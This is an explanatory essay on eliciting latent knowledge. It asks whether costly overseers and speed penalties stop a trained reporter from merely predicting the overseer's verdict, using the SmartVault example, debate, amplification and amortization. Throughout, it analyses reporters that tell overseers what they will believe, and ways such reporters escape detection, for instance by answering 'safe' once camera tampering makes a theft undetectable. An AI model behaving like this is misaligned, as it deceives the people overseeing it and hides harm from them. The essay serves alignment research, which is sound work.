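# Predicting an expensive overseer's verdict without running its reasoning

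## Expensive overseers and the two kinds of reporter

Developers train many AI systems by having people rate their answers, then making the systems more likely to give the kinds of answers that were rated highly. This method depends on raters being able to tell good answers from bad ones. When they can't, a system that has learned to predict what raters will approve scores at least as well as one that reports what it has worked out about the world.

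Several research proposals replace the single rater with something stronger, such as a panel that deliberates for weeks or a person who listens to two AI systems argue. The overseer is whoever or whatever supplies the labels, and the verdict is its final answer, as distinct from the reasoning that led to it. A stronger overseer should make fewer mistakes, but it also takes more time or computation to run. One argument is that this is itself a protection, because copying the overseer's reasoning would take more computation than answering honestly.

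### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. It has a camera, many other sensors and many actuators that people cannot operate well, so an AI system operates them. The system has a learned predictor that takes the camera's observations so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and outputs the video it predicts the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. A search procedure tries many sequences and picks one whose predicted video would look good to a human judge.

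People can follow the simplest plans step by step, but they must judge the complicated ones almost entirely from the video. A plan might swap the diamond for a fake or feed the camera a false picture, and the predicted video would still show a diamond on its pedestal. Extra cameras help only until a plan fools them too. But the predictor must represent the trick somewhere in its internal state, since otherwise it could not have predicted what a doctored camera would show. Christiano and colleagues call the task of getting such information out "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK).

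The first attempt at a solution adds a second output to the predictor, called the reporter. It uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions in plain language, such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People create its training data by labeling scenarios in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. The hope is that a reporter that answers these easy questions perfectly will also answer the hard ones truthfully.

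This training could produce two very different reporters. To illustrate, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human labeller each reason with a Bayes net, a graph of variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that feed into it. The labeller's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. An honest reporter translates from the predictor's net to the labeller's. It searches the predictor's variables for the diamond, checks which of the labeller's categories its coordinates fall under, and reports that category.

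An overseer simulator takes only the action sequence and the video from the predictor. It infers what a person who saw them would conclude and outputs that conclusion.

The 2021 report calls the two reporters the "direct translator" and the "human simulator". *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a proposal for training language models under varying standards of oversight, still uses these names. "Overseer simulator" is a broader term that also covers cases where the labels come from a committee or from a person with AI assistants.

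Suppose a thief steals the diamond in full view of the camera. The predictor's state represents the diamond as being in the thief's bag, so the honest reporter answers that it is gone. A person watching would conclude the same, so the overseer simulator also answers that it is gone. Both answers match the label, so both reporters get zero loss, the error score that training reduces. Now suppose the thief first fixes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. The honest reporter still answers that the diamond is gone, but the overseer simulator answers that it is safe. Training cannot correct the simulator here, because the photograph also fools the person who labels the data.

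If the training data mislabels a theft like that as "safe", the simulator scores better than the honest reporter instead of tying with it. The simulator reproduces the mistake and incurs no loss, while the honest reporter incurs a loss for a true answer.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns both observations into theorems. Its example is a model trained on a human engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, the model may have learned to predict the engineer's verdict rather than correctness. The two differ on adversarial code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. The theorems concern "robustly capable" agents, whose behaviour stays optimal for their goal however the environment shifts. If the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, every robustly capable agent is a simulator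 of the evaluator. Random mistakes, which no model can predict, do less harm. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce the simulator, provided that the training procedure does not favour some capable agents over others.

That proviso leaves room for a remedy, because a training procedure can take account of something besides the answers, such as how much computing the reporter does to reach them. If the overseer's reasoning takes a lot of computing, a reporter that simulates it might need more computing than the other kind.

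### Making the overseer expensive

The simplest way is to give people more time. In *Predicting Slow Judgments*, Evans considers agents that aim for the approval people would give after slow judgment, which can involve mathematical reasoning, scientific experiments and moral deliberation. These labels are scarce because each one takes so long to produce. If an engineer needs a 40-hour week to assess one plan for the SmartVault, a thousand labels take 40,000 hours, or about twenty working years. Evans suggests collecting plenty of signals that are easier to get, such as people's quick judgments, and using them to help predict the slow ones.

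Debate gives the judge help rather than more time. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a version in which two AI agents take turns making short statements about a question, up to a fixed limit, and a human then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to point out the other's errors. In a first experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit, and the agents competed to convince it. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

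The theoretical case for debate rests on an analogy with complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. Suppose a judge can do only a polynomial amount of work, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, the judge can settle questions in the class NP, where a short proof exists and the judge can check it. Irving and colleagues argue that with two debaters who play optimally, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, which covers everything a computer can work out with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. The verdict can therefore depend on far more reasoning than the judge does, and the debaters do most of the computation. Some versions require even more. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes one with cross-examination, in which a debater questions a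 copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate.

Debate makes human judges more accurate but not reliable. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people's accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, while hearing a single expert argue for one answer produced no such gain. Weighted voting among several human judges did best, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. When language models were the judges, no method of combining them improved accuracy significantly. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) cautions that exposing a flaw in an argument helps only if the human judge recognises it as a flaw. So even a panel that has heard debates can be wrong on about a third of the questions, which leaves many cases where an honest reporter and an overseer simulator would disagree.

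An amplification tree spreads the work over many assisted humans or models. The one at the top splits the question into smaller questions and hands these to assistants, who split theirs in turn. "Is the diamond safe?" might become "Does any action affect the camera?" and "Does anything leave the room?", and the splitting continues until someone can answer each question immediately. Each participant then combines the answers they receive and passes the result back up. Christiano and colleagues describe the core idea of schemes such as amplification and debate as breaking tasks down until a human can evaluate the smallest pieces directly.

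The cost grows quickly with depth. With ten sub-questions to each question and five rounds of splitting, the number of calls, counting one for each question in the tree, is

1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 = 111,111.

At one minute per call, a single verdict takes about 1,850 hours of work, or 46 forty-hour weeks. Ninety per cent of that work is in the bottom row. If everyone in a row works at the same time, the verdict takes about six minutes, but the amount of work is the same. A sixth round of splitting raises the total to 1,111,111 calls and roughly 18,500 hours.

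Running such a tree for every question that a deployed system has to answer would take too much computation. The usual plan is distillation, in which developers run the slow system on a sample of questions, then train a fast model to reproduce its outputs. In iterated distillation and amplification, the fast model becomes the assistant in a new tree, and developers distil that tree and repeat the cycle. If distillation lost nothing, a second tree of the same shape, with the distilled model answering the bottom row, would match a tree ten rounds deep, which would need about 11 billion calls to run in full.

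### Charging the reporter for its computing

An overseer's expense does nothing to the reporter by itself. Training compares the reporter's answers with the labels, and a label that took a year of work looks the same as one that took a second. To make computation count, developers can add a speed penalty, a term in the training objective that favours reporters which use less computation per answer. In the form that Christiano and colleagues sketch, training minimises

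*L* + *λT*,

where *L* is the loss on the reporter's answers, *T* is the time the reporter takes to produce them, and *λ* is a positive constant that sets the exchange rate between the two. If two reporters have the same *L*, the faster one wins. With *λ* at 0.1, the value in their sketch, a reporter that saves one unit of time can afford an extra 0.1 of loss and still break even, so a slightly inaccurate reporter can beat an accurate one if it is fast enough.

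The penalty has an effect only if the reporter's learned parameters control how long it runs. The 2021 report adds that, in practice, developers would calculate this time from the model's architecture and input instead of using a clock, so that gradient-based training can adjust it. A speed penalty should favour honesty because looking up a fact the predictor has already worked out is likely to take less time than reconstructing an overseer's whole line of thought.

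But *T* measures the reporter's time, so it includes the overseer's 1,850 hours only if the reporter repeats the overseer's work. Many slow procedures have results that a fast one can predict. For example, a post office clerk might take two minutes to weigh a parcel, measure it and look up the price. After a few thousand parcels, the clerk can glance at one and name the price in a second, and is usually right. Computer scientists call this amortization, which means doing the work up front, in training, to learn a fast map from the inputs of a slow process to its outputs. Distillation is amortization with an expensive AI system or an assisted human as the slow process.

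The clerk also guesses from size, shape and wrapping instead of doing the calculation. These features usually correlate with the price, but the guess would be wrong for a shoebox full of coins.

An overseer simulator can be exact or use shortcuts. An exact simulator predicts the verdict by carrying out the overseer's reasoning step by step. For the tree above, this means the equivalent of 111,111 calls inside the reporter for every question. A shortcut simulator predicts the verdict from learned heuristics without carrying out the reasoning. In the SmartVault, it might have learned that overseers nearly always conclude "safe" when the last frame shows a diamond and the recording has no gaps. Christiano and colleagues already allow for some approximation of this kind. They grant that perfect inference in the human's Bayes net is computationally intractable, so they have their bad reporter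 do the best inference it can.

A shortcut simulator will sometimes predict the wrong verdict, and each error on a training question adds to *L*. If errors are rare, its loss and *T* are both low, and it still answers "safe" when a photograph covers the lens. A speed penalty that rules out exact simulation may barely affect the shortcut, so the overseer could still be simulated approximately.

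## The case that an overseer's expense protects against simulation

A shortcut simulator threatens this defence only if it predicts verdicts accurately enough to compete with an honest reporter. The argument for expensive overseers is that the simulator won't be that accurate on hard questions, because a reporter would have to do much of the deliberating itself to predict where weeks of deliberation will end up. An honest reporter has less to do, because the predictor has already worked out what happens.

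The impossibility theorems do not refute this argument, because it depends on inference requiring computing power. Friedl and colleagues assume that every agent makes the best possible use of its model of the world, and they set aside the possibility that one agent reasons better than another because it has more computing power. Computation does not limit inference in their setting, so having to simulate the evaluator puts an agent at no disadvantage.

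### Reusing the predictor's inference

Inference in a Bayes net means working out the probable values of unobserved variables. Christiano and colleagues explain why this can be hard. A program can easily generate a possible world from the net by starting at the top and drawing a value for each variable in turn. Going from an observation back to its causes is much harder, because the program has to find the best explanation for what it observed.

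An overseer simulator has to reason backwards like this in the overseer's net for every question it answers. Even the answer to "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" depends on how the overseer would explain the whole video. The honest reporter can skip this step because the predictor already did the inference when it predicted the video.

Christiano and colleagues describe one person who operates the vault and tries to fool another person, who watches. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42, and builds a plan around flaw 9. The watcher thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. The operator supplies the label, so a reporter that imitates the watcher gets this question wrong.

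A simulator would have to check for all hundred flaws to get the overseer's verdict right. If a plan can combine three of them, there are 161,700 combinations to check. But the predictor already had to identify flaw 9 to predict the video, so the honest reporter just looks it up.

However, answering even a simple question may take a lot of computation if the predictor's net has 10 trillion variables, because the honest reporter might have to examine a great many of them. If the simulator's computation stayed the same while the predictor grew, the honest reporter would eventually become the slower of the two. Christiano and colleagues reply that the simulator's computation could grow too, because its inference is only approximate and more computation could keep improving its answers. The honest reporter's speed advantage may therefore grow as predictors get bigger.

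Hubinger (2022), in *Musings on the Speed Prior*, restates this argument in a stronger form, although he doubts that it works. A speed prior is a built-in preference for models that compute quickly, and a speed penalty is one way to create it. Hubinger grants that with unlimited computing, the speed prior would favor the simulator. The computation the simulator needs depends on the size of the overseer's net, while the computation the honest reporter needs depends on the size of the predictor's net, which should be much larger in a superhuman system. But with any finite amount of computing, neither reporter can do perfect inference, so each one's loss depends on how much inference its answers draw on.

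A simple model shows what follows. Suppose the predictor spends an amount of computation *P* on each scenario. Suppose also that a simulator must spend about *P* in the overseer's net to answer as accurately as the honest reporter, which spends only *d* on translation. The two reporters then have the same loss, and the difference between their speed penalties is

*λ*(*P* − *d*).

When this advantage is positive, training favours the honest reporter. If developers double the predictor's computation, *P* doubles, and the advantage grows unless *d* grows just as quickly. If translating takes as much work as predicting, the advantage disappears.

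The assumption that the simulator must use about *P* matters most. It is reasonable if the training questions are so hard that extra inference keeps improving the answers. But if a little inference in the overseer's net is enough to answer every training question correctly, as Christiano and colleagues concede it might be, the simulator can use far less than *P*.

They also describe a stricter penalty, which penalizes the reporter for the computation behind every part of the predictor's state that it reads. The predictor works out events in order and finishes with the predicted video. Suppose a thief takes the diamond behind a fake screen, and the screen rips long after the thief leaves. An honest reporter can answer "the diamond is gone" as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft. A simulator has to keep reading until the predictor has worked out whether the rip will be visible on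 camera, because the person's verdict depends on it. The simulator therefore incurs a larger penalty when late evidence matters, though sometimes a reporter can predict early on what a person will end up believing.

### Overseers that grow with the computing budget

So far, the overseer has been a person whose abilities stay fixed while the predictor improves. In the proposals that the 2021 report considers, however, AI assistants help the overseer understand the world. A reader pointed out in an online discussion of the report that more computing power would allow more of this help. The overseer would then learn more, and a reporter would have more to imitate. The computation needed to simulate the overseer should therefore grow as the predictor improves instead of staying constant.

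The reader was questioning an argument about description length, which is the amount of information needed to specify a reporter. The report argues that as the predictor's net grows, the description of honest translation can keep getting longer, while the description of the overseer stays the same length. Christiano agreed that better assistants could raise the simulator's description length as well as its computation, but he had more hope for computation. The best understanding that people can reach by doing science may have a fixed limit to its complexity, and he thought it more plausible that developers could find a source of computational difficulty that keeps growing.

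Sharing parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, also limits how much the overseer's description length grows. Christiano often imagines the assistants using the same parameters as the predictor, because a large separate set would add a lot to the cost of training. The assistants might then contain little information that the predictor lacks. They can still run for a very long time on a single question, so the overseer's computation can grow even if its description length hardly does.

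Another reader asked whether reusing the predictor's inference would also shorten the honest reporter's description. Christiano replied that it could shorten the description by at most the length of the description of the human's model, however big the predictor gets, but that it could save as much computation as the human's model uses for inference, which can grow with the computers available.

He also argued that developers would not need many high-quality labels to rule out bad reporters, so they could use a lot of computation on each one. Suppose a developer has 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for training and reserves a tenth of them for producing labels. With ten thousand labels, each one gets 10²⁰ operations. If the reporter uses 10¹⁴ operations to answer a question, each label takes a million times as much computation as an answer. An exact simulator would have to repeat all 10²⁰ operations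 for each answer.

Christiano did not hold these views strongly, and he did not think description length and computation are fundamentally different. The exchange weakens the objection that a fixed overseer becomes easy for a predictor to simulate as the predictor grows, but it gives no reason to think putting more computation into a verdict makes it harder to predict without simulation.

### Predicting the result of long thought

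In work on predicting human plans, alignment researchers have discussed another reason to think those other means are limited. People working on a hard problem use quick pattern recognition to choose what to think about, think about it, and then choose again. If someone spends two weeks on a difficult mathematical question, a system that predicts their answer may also have to break the question into parts and solve each one. If it chooses unhelpful parts, it will need an enormous amount of computing to get anywhere. So it has to be about as good as the person at choosing what to think about, even if its steps are different.

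This argument is more convincing for long deliberation than for short. Pattern recognition might be enough to predict what someone will say after a minute's thought, but it is much less likely to predict the result of several hours of original research. Giving an overseer more time could therefore make its verdicts too hard for shallow pattern recognition to predict. The extra time might even favour honesty directly, because if the overseer usually reaches the right answer, the quickest way to predict its verdict may be to find that answer, which the predictor may already have done.

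The argument relies on a picture of how people think rather than on measurements, and the person who proposed it in that discussion was not fully convinced by it. It also doesn't imply that predicting a verdict takes as much computation as reaching it. Deliberation includes dead ends, and in an amplification tree, hundreds of assistants may be given the same sub-question. A simulator that chose its steps better than the overseer could reach the same verdict with far less computation. At most, the argument shows that predicting a hard verdict takes some minimum amount of computation, which might be well below what the overseer uses.

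### Checking answers against each other

Developers could also make simulation require more computation by comparing a reporter's answers across many scenarios. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, some of the vault's plans repeatedly access one location in memory, which the predictor has learned can corrupt the camera. For these plans, it gives a 49% chance that the camera will be compromised and a 1% chance that the vault will stop the thief, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. A person can see the accesses but doesn't know what they do, and still gives each possibility a 1% chance.

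When the diamond looks safe, the simulator reasons as this person would. Either someone tampered with the camera or the vault stopped the thief, and the two explanations seem equally likely. Over many scenarios, the simulator reports tampering about 25% of the time and a successful defence equally often, but hardly ever both. If the two events were unrelated, they would occur together about 6% of the time. The honest reporter's answers include tampering in 49% of scenarios, a successful defence in 1% and both in about 0.5%, as expected if the two events were unrelated.

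A person who reviewed enough answers could notice the simulator's pattern and penalise it. Hiding the pattern would require determining whether the person overestimates or underestimates how often the diamond looks safe after these memory accesses. The obvious way is to run the predictor on several more scenarios. This takes more compute as the predictor grows, although a smaller model might provide the same information with less.

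The simulator's task is even harder if it does not know which other scenarios the developers will compare. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a setting in complexity theory where a weak judge questions several provers who cannot communicate. A single prover can work out the most convincing thing to say with a polynomial amount of memory. Two provers must keep their stories consistent whatever the judge asks either of them. In general, they cannot construct a false story that does this even in exponential time, so telling the truth may be the easiest way for them to agree.

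The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) describes another way to make simulation harder. Some of the 197 proposals the Center received for eliciting latent knowledge would compress the predictor's state before the reporter reads it. The compressed version would contain enough information to answer many questions, but not enough to reconstruct the video a person would see. A compressor could defeat this by simulating the person and storing the person's conclusions. But the most straightforward way to do that is to go through every possible world, and the Center thought the proposal would make it harder for a bad reporter to succeed. It also thought that in some settings there would be ways to approximate the same result with little computation.

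These methods could be useful even if honesty is not the policy that requires the least computation overall. Christiano and colleagues would be satisfied if the trained reporter contained an honest translation of the predictor's state alongside other time-saving tricks. Developers might then recover the translation through imitative generalization, a speculative method that searches for information that helps a person with AI assistants do a task well. Here, the task would be to answer the training questions as quickly and accurately as possible. Once the search had found both the translation and the tricks, the person could use the translation and ignore the tricks. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible, but less than 50% likely, that researchers could improve the penalties enough for a typical bad reporter to contain such a translation.

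### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes that developers apply a speed penalty, that honest reporting is cheap, and that no third reporter is both cheap and accurate.

Whether the penalty deters simulation also depends on what it measures. If a reporter is a circuit of simple operations, developers can penalize the total number of operations or the circuit's depth, which is the length of its longest chain of operations. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, a review of the arguments about speed priors, bases the case for honest reporters on a penalty on depth or running time. Such a penalty works for an overseer who thinks through a long sequence of steps, but not for an amplification tree. Everyone in a row of the tree can work at the same time, so the depth penalty for simulating the tree exactly would be small, whereas a penalty on total operations would count every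 call.

Honest reporting takes little computation only if the facts that people ask about are easy to find in the predictor's state. In current neural networks, a familiar concept may correspond to a complicated function of many internal values. In several counterexamples to contest entries, the Alignment Research Center supposed that simulating a human is much simpler and faster than translating honestly. If that is true, a speed penalty will favour the simulator. Reusing the predictor's inference makes this less likely, but nobody has shown that reuse prevents it.

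A third possible reporter neither translates the predictor's state nor carries out the overseer's reasoning. An extreme example is a lookup table that stores the answer to every training question. It is fast and makes no errors in training, but it is useless for new questions. Hubinger points out that a strong enough speed penalty can favour such a table. Developers could discourage it by also penalising long descriptions, but this might also penalise the honest reporter if translating from a complicated predictor requires a long description.

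Hubinger thinks the argument's main weakness is that an honest reporter must offer a better trade-off between accuracy and computation than every alternative, not just use less computation than an exact simulator. Christiano and colleagues accept this requirement, and say developers would need training questions for which honest translation saves more time than any other change to the simulator. They could not rule out that such questions exist, and they thought this approach was much more promising than the ones they had considered before it. The main dispute is whether a simulator that takes shortcuts could be a third kind of reporter, one that is accurate and needs little computation.

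## The case that a costly verdict can be predicted cheaply

To compete with an honest reporter, a shortcut simulator has to learn to predict an overseer's conclusions without learning to deliberate as the overseer does. Engineers already train similar models in other fields. For example, a walking robot's controller could find the best torque for each joint by solving a new optimization problem every time the robot moves, but this is usually too slow, so engineers train a neural network to predict the torques directly from the robot's position. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) sets out a general theory of such methods, and most of it carries over to overseers.

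### What amortized prediction minimises

Let *x* stand for a question and everything the reporter can read about the scenario, and let *V*(*x*) be the overseer's verdict. A fast model with parameters *θ* gives the answer *f*(*x*; *θ*). Amortization means choosing the parameters that minimise

E[ *ℓ*( *f*(*x*; *θ*), *V*(*x*) ) ],

where *ℓ* measures the error on one question and E takes the average over the distribution of training questions. For a yes-or-no verdict, *ℓ* can be 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, which makes the whole expression an error rate.

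The overseer's work does not appear in this expression, because *V*(*x*) is already a finished label when training uses it. Suppose one verdict costs *C*, developers collect *N* of them, and the trained model then answers *M* questions at a running cost of *R* each. Leaving aside the cost of fitting the model, the average cost per answer is

*NC*/*M* + *R*.

The first term shrinks as the model answers more questions, and *R* depends only on the size of the model and how long it runs. With the five-round amplification tree, a thousand verdicts take 1.85 million hours of work. Spread over a billion answers, that is less than seven seconds each. A sixth round of splitting would require ten times as much labelling work but would not change *R* or the speed penalty.

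Expense can still matter indirectly. If the labelling budget is fixed, more expensive verdicts mean fewer labels, and a model trained on fewer examples will usually predict less well. But the honest reporter trains on the same labels, so a shortage makes it less accurate too. Longer deliberation may also produce verdicts that follow no simple pattern, but that depends on what the deliberation consists of, not on how expensive it is. For example, a tree in which every question goes to ten assistants in ten different wordings uses far more computation than one in which each question is asked once, yet it may return the same verdicts.

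Amos distinguishes fully amortized models, which never evaluate the function whose minimum they predict, from semi-amortized models, which do, typically by improving a first guess with a few steps of ordinary optimization. Simulators of an overseer could vary in the same way. One might guess the verdict outright, while another might carry out the two or three most important lines of reasoning and guess the rest. A speed penalty lets training settle at whatever point between exact simulation and pure guesswork best trades off accuracy against speed.

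Full amortization can save a lot of time. In an example with images of handwritten digits, Amos reports that a network handled a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds. The method tends to work best when the solutions are predictable, the inputs don't vary too widely and the output is fairly small, usually hundreds or thousands of numbers. A verdict is often a single word, so its size is no obstacle. But these methods usually assume that the solution changes smoothly with the input, and a verdict may not. One altered instruction can turn a safe plan for the SmartVault into a theft, and an overseer who notices the change will reverse the verdict.

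### What a shortcut exploits

A verdict contains very little of the reasoning behind it. If overseers answer "safe" for 95% of plans, each verdict carries about 0.29 bits of information on average, while the 111,111 calls behind it might run to millions of words. A model that always predicts "safe" is wrong only 5% of the time. But a short answer can still be hard to find. If the verdict depends on whether an encrypted message says "yes" or "no", it carries at most one bit, but finding that bit without the key could take an impossible amount of computing.

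Most questions are also easier than the procedure for answering them. An overseer who spends a week on every plan spends a week on the obviously harmless ones too. Suppose that only 2% of the training questions need the full week, and that a shortcut gets half of those wrong and everything else right. Its error rate is 1%. If the shortcut takes time *s*, and an honest reporter takes time *d* and makes no errors, training with a speed penalty favours the shortcut when

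0.01 < *λ*(*d* − *s*).

With *λ* at 0.1, the shortcut scores better than honest translation if it saves more than a tenth of a unit of time, and worse if honest translation is faster. The week the overseer takes counts only against exact simulation, so a slower overseer pushes training away from exact simulators and towards either honest reporters or shortcuts. Shallow pattern recognition may well fail to predict the result of long, original research, but a simulator can get those questions wrong and still score well if they are rare.

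A model can also skip steps that the overseer has to take, or it can reorganise the work. In an amplification tree, one assistant might find that a plan cuts the power to the camera, which settles the verdict, while hundreds of others are still checking the floor and the ventilation. A model that has seen many such plans can look for the power cut first. To see how reorganising helps, suppose a rule sends a visitor from each of 64 rooms to another room, and the overseer finds where the visitor will be after 64 moves by following them one at a time. A model can instead apply the rule twice to make a table showing where each room leads after two moves, then apply that table twice to make one for four moves. Six doublings in all give a table for 64 moves, and each question then takes a single lookup.

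### Easy inference on the training questions

Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample to the basic speed penalty in which the training questions are too easy. If exact inference in the overseer's net were feasible, simulating the overseer would take a fixed amount of computation, and honest translation would be slower than simulation for a large enough predictor.

They don't think exact inference is feasible in general, because the real world contains exponentially hard inference problems, such as recovering a message from its encrypted form. But a simulator needs to solve these problems only if the answers to training questions depend on them. Adding such questions to the training set might not help distinguish the simulator from the honest reporter. If the predictor can't read an encrypted message, the honest reporter can't look up what it says, so neither reporter can answer a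 question that depends on it.

A question therefore favours honesty only if the predictor has already solved the hard part and stored the result where a reporter can find it quickly, developers have a correct label, and the video contains no easy clue to the answer. These requirements conflict. If a theft leaves visible traces, a simulator can learn to recognise them, but if it leaves none, the predictor may not have needed to work out that the theft happened in order to predict the video.

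Christiano and colleagues look for training methods that work in the worst case, so a counterexample matters even if it is unlikely. This counterexample shows that a speed penalty can't guarantee an honest reporter, but not how often real training sets would be too easy.

### Knowing what people will believe before knowing what is true

The stricter penalty also counts the computation used to produce each of the predictor's variables that the reporter reads. It relies on the simulator having to wait for late evidence, so it fails when it becomes clear early on what people will end up believing.

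Christiano and colleagues imagine a robber who tampers with the camera before touching the diamond. The camera will then show the diamond in its place whatever happens. The robber is skilled enough to leave no other clue, and will carry out the theft only if nobody can detect it. At the moment of tampering, the predictor hasn't yet computed whether the robber will take the diamond, but it can already predict that nobody watching will think the diamond was taken.

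Suppose the predictor works through this scenario in 1,000 steps, with the tampering at step 100 and the robber's final decision at step 600. An honest reporter has to read at least as far as step 600. A simulator can answer "safe" at step 100, so its penalty for the predictor's work is about a sixth of the honest reporter's.

Under this penalty, the best strategy is to read the predictor's variables in order and stop when reading more is unlikely to improve the answer enough to justify the extra computing. If each new variable takes a lot of computing, it can be worth working hard to find a reason to stop. An honest reporter stops and answers "safe" when it has good reason to think the diamond will be in the room. A dishonest one stops when it has good reason to think either that the diamond will be there or that a person will believe it is. Because its rule is looser, the dishonest reporter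 never has to read longer than the honest one, and it can use a rough probabilistic model that is less accurate than full inference but sometimes confident enough to answer.

The looser rule gains an advantage even if it saves time on only some of the training questions. In an uneventful scenario, it may soon be clear that the camera will show nothing unusual, even though the predictor still has to work out what is happening behind the walls. Stopping early gives the right answer with less computation. Once developers use the reporter to choose plans, the search procedure may select plans that tamper with the camera, because those plans get the answer "safe".

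An overseer that does more work doesn't necessarily avoid this problem. Weeks of deliberation can't uncover a theft that left no trace in the evidence, and a simulator that recognises this can predict the verdict before deliberation begins. The extra work makes the verdict harder to predict only if the overseer might find something new.

### Distillation needs predictable verdicts

Many proposals for overseers that need a lot of time or compute also depend on predicting their verdicts with much less. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* defines Amp(M) as the procedure in which a human answers a question with help from a model M. Imitative amplification repeatedly trains M to imitate Amp(M). This training is a form of distillation, and it works only if M can learn to predict what the slower Amp(M) will answer.

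In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tried the method on five small algorithmic tasks. One was to find the distance between two points in a network with 64 points and 128 one-way links. A hand-written procedure took the place of the human and broke each question into easier ones. The model being trained answered these, then learned to predict the result of combining its answers. A second model learned to imitate the hand-written procedure so that the researchers could use the procedure itself less often.

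The model trained with amplification learned the tasks almost as quickly as one trained directly on correct answers, though it needed about twice as much computation per question. Direct training took tens of millions of correct answers, whereas amplification took only tens of thousands of examples of how to break questions down. Running the breakdown as a recursive program would have been inefficient for every task.

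Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei hope the finished model will approximate an exponentially large team of copies of the human, but they don't expect it to follow the team's procedure. The tree exists only to generate training data, and the model may learn heuristics that handle a problem as a whole. They see this flexibility as an advantage, because solving the parts of a problem separately can be much less efficient. By the standards of the speed-penalty argument, however, such a model could be a shortcut simulator of an enormous tree.

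The experiment is only weak evidence that such simulators would work for human overseers. The tasks had exact answers, and no people took part. The model also learned in stages, each time from a system only modestly better than itself, instead of learning the whole tree at once. A model trained on only a few thousand finished labels might fail to learn a verdict that can be learned in many small steps.

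Even so, distillation requires a fast model that predicts the overseer's verdicts accurately, while the overseer's heavy computation protects honesty only if fast models predict those verdicts badly. Using the overseer only to label data, without distilling it, doesn't avoid this conflict. Fitting a reporter to those labels is also amortization, because it produces a fast model of slow verdicts. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), much of the research on how weaker overseers can supervise stronger systems uses oversight to produce training signals. For example, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies debate as a way to produce rewards for a stronger model.

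A better defense of expensive overseers is that, if the overseer is usually right, an honest reporter can predict its verdict accurately with little compute by looking up the truth. Distillation could therefore succeed even if low-compute simulators failed, provided that nothing except the truth predicted the verdict nearly as well. This condition is much more demanding than making the overseer expensive, and an amplification tree doesn't guarantee it.

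### Acting on verdicts that nobody has reached

In some of Christiano's other proposals, an AI acts on predicted verdicts nearly all the time. His Arbital essay *Human in counterfactual loop* describes an autonomous system that flips a coin whenever it needs a judgment, with a small probability of heads, such as 0.001%. If the coin lands heads, the system consults a person, who may not answer until long after the decision. Whichever way the coin lands, the system acts on its prediction of what the person would say if consulted.

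At this rate, a million decisions lead to about ten consultations. If each consultation takes a 40-hour week, the person does 400 hours of work instead of 40 million. The real consultations provide training data, keep the person in practice and give the system an actual event to predict. Because they are rare, the person can spend much longer thinking about each one than would otherwise be practical.

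Christiano acknowledges that a system with a poor understanding of people will make mistakes that a human overseer would catch. He expects good enough predictors to exist by the time AI reaches broadly human level, because predicting a person's judgment never requires superhuman ability. This argument is more convincing for one person's opinion than for the conclusions of a large group working with AI assistants for months. He also suggests that in some cases developers could record the circumstances of a decision and test whether an AI or a human is better at predicting the result of extended deliberation about it.

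Such a system is an overseer simulator by design. If its predictions are accurate, it fails only where human oversight would also have failed, including every case in which a photograph over the lens would have fooled the overseer.

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) went further and defined a goal by a deliberation too long for anyone to carry out. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the general approach "indirect normativity": developers specify a process for working out what is good instead of trying to write down what is good. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the utility of a possible world as how good someone would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection. The 2012 proposal aimed to make such a definition precise enough to write as a program, which would output the utility if it ran for an extremely long time. An AI pursuing this goal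 would not need to run the program. It would reason about the likely output, much as people can reason about where a long discussion would lead.

Christiano presented this as the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He didn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

Readers soon questioned whether an AI could predict the output without running the program, and one suggested that it might use vast resources to do the calculation after all. Christiano later gave a related reason for revising the proposal: an AI that could acquire power might still be unable to reason about such an abstract definition. In the version that Christiano and colleagues published in 2021, a person chooses whom they would most trust to decide for them, often themselves a day later. The chosen person then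 chooses someone in the same way, and so on. The AI predicts the choices of people living fairly ordinary lives, and it can use heuristics instead of working out each possible future in detail.

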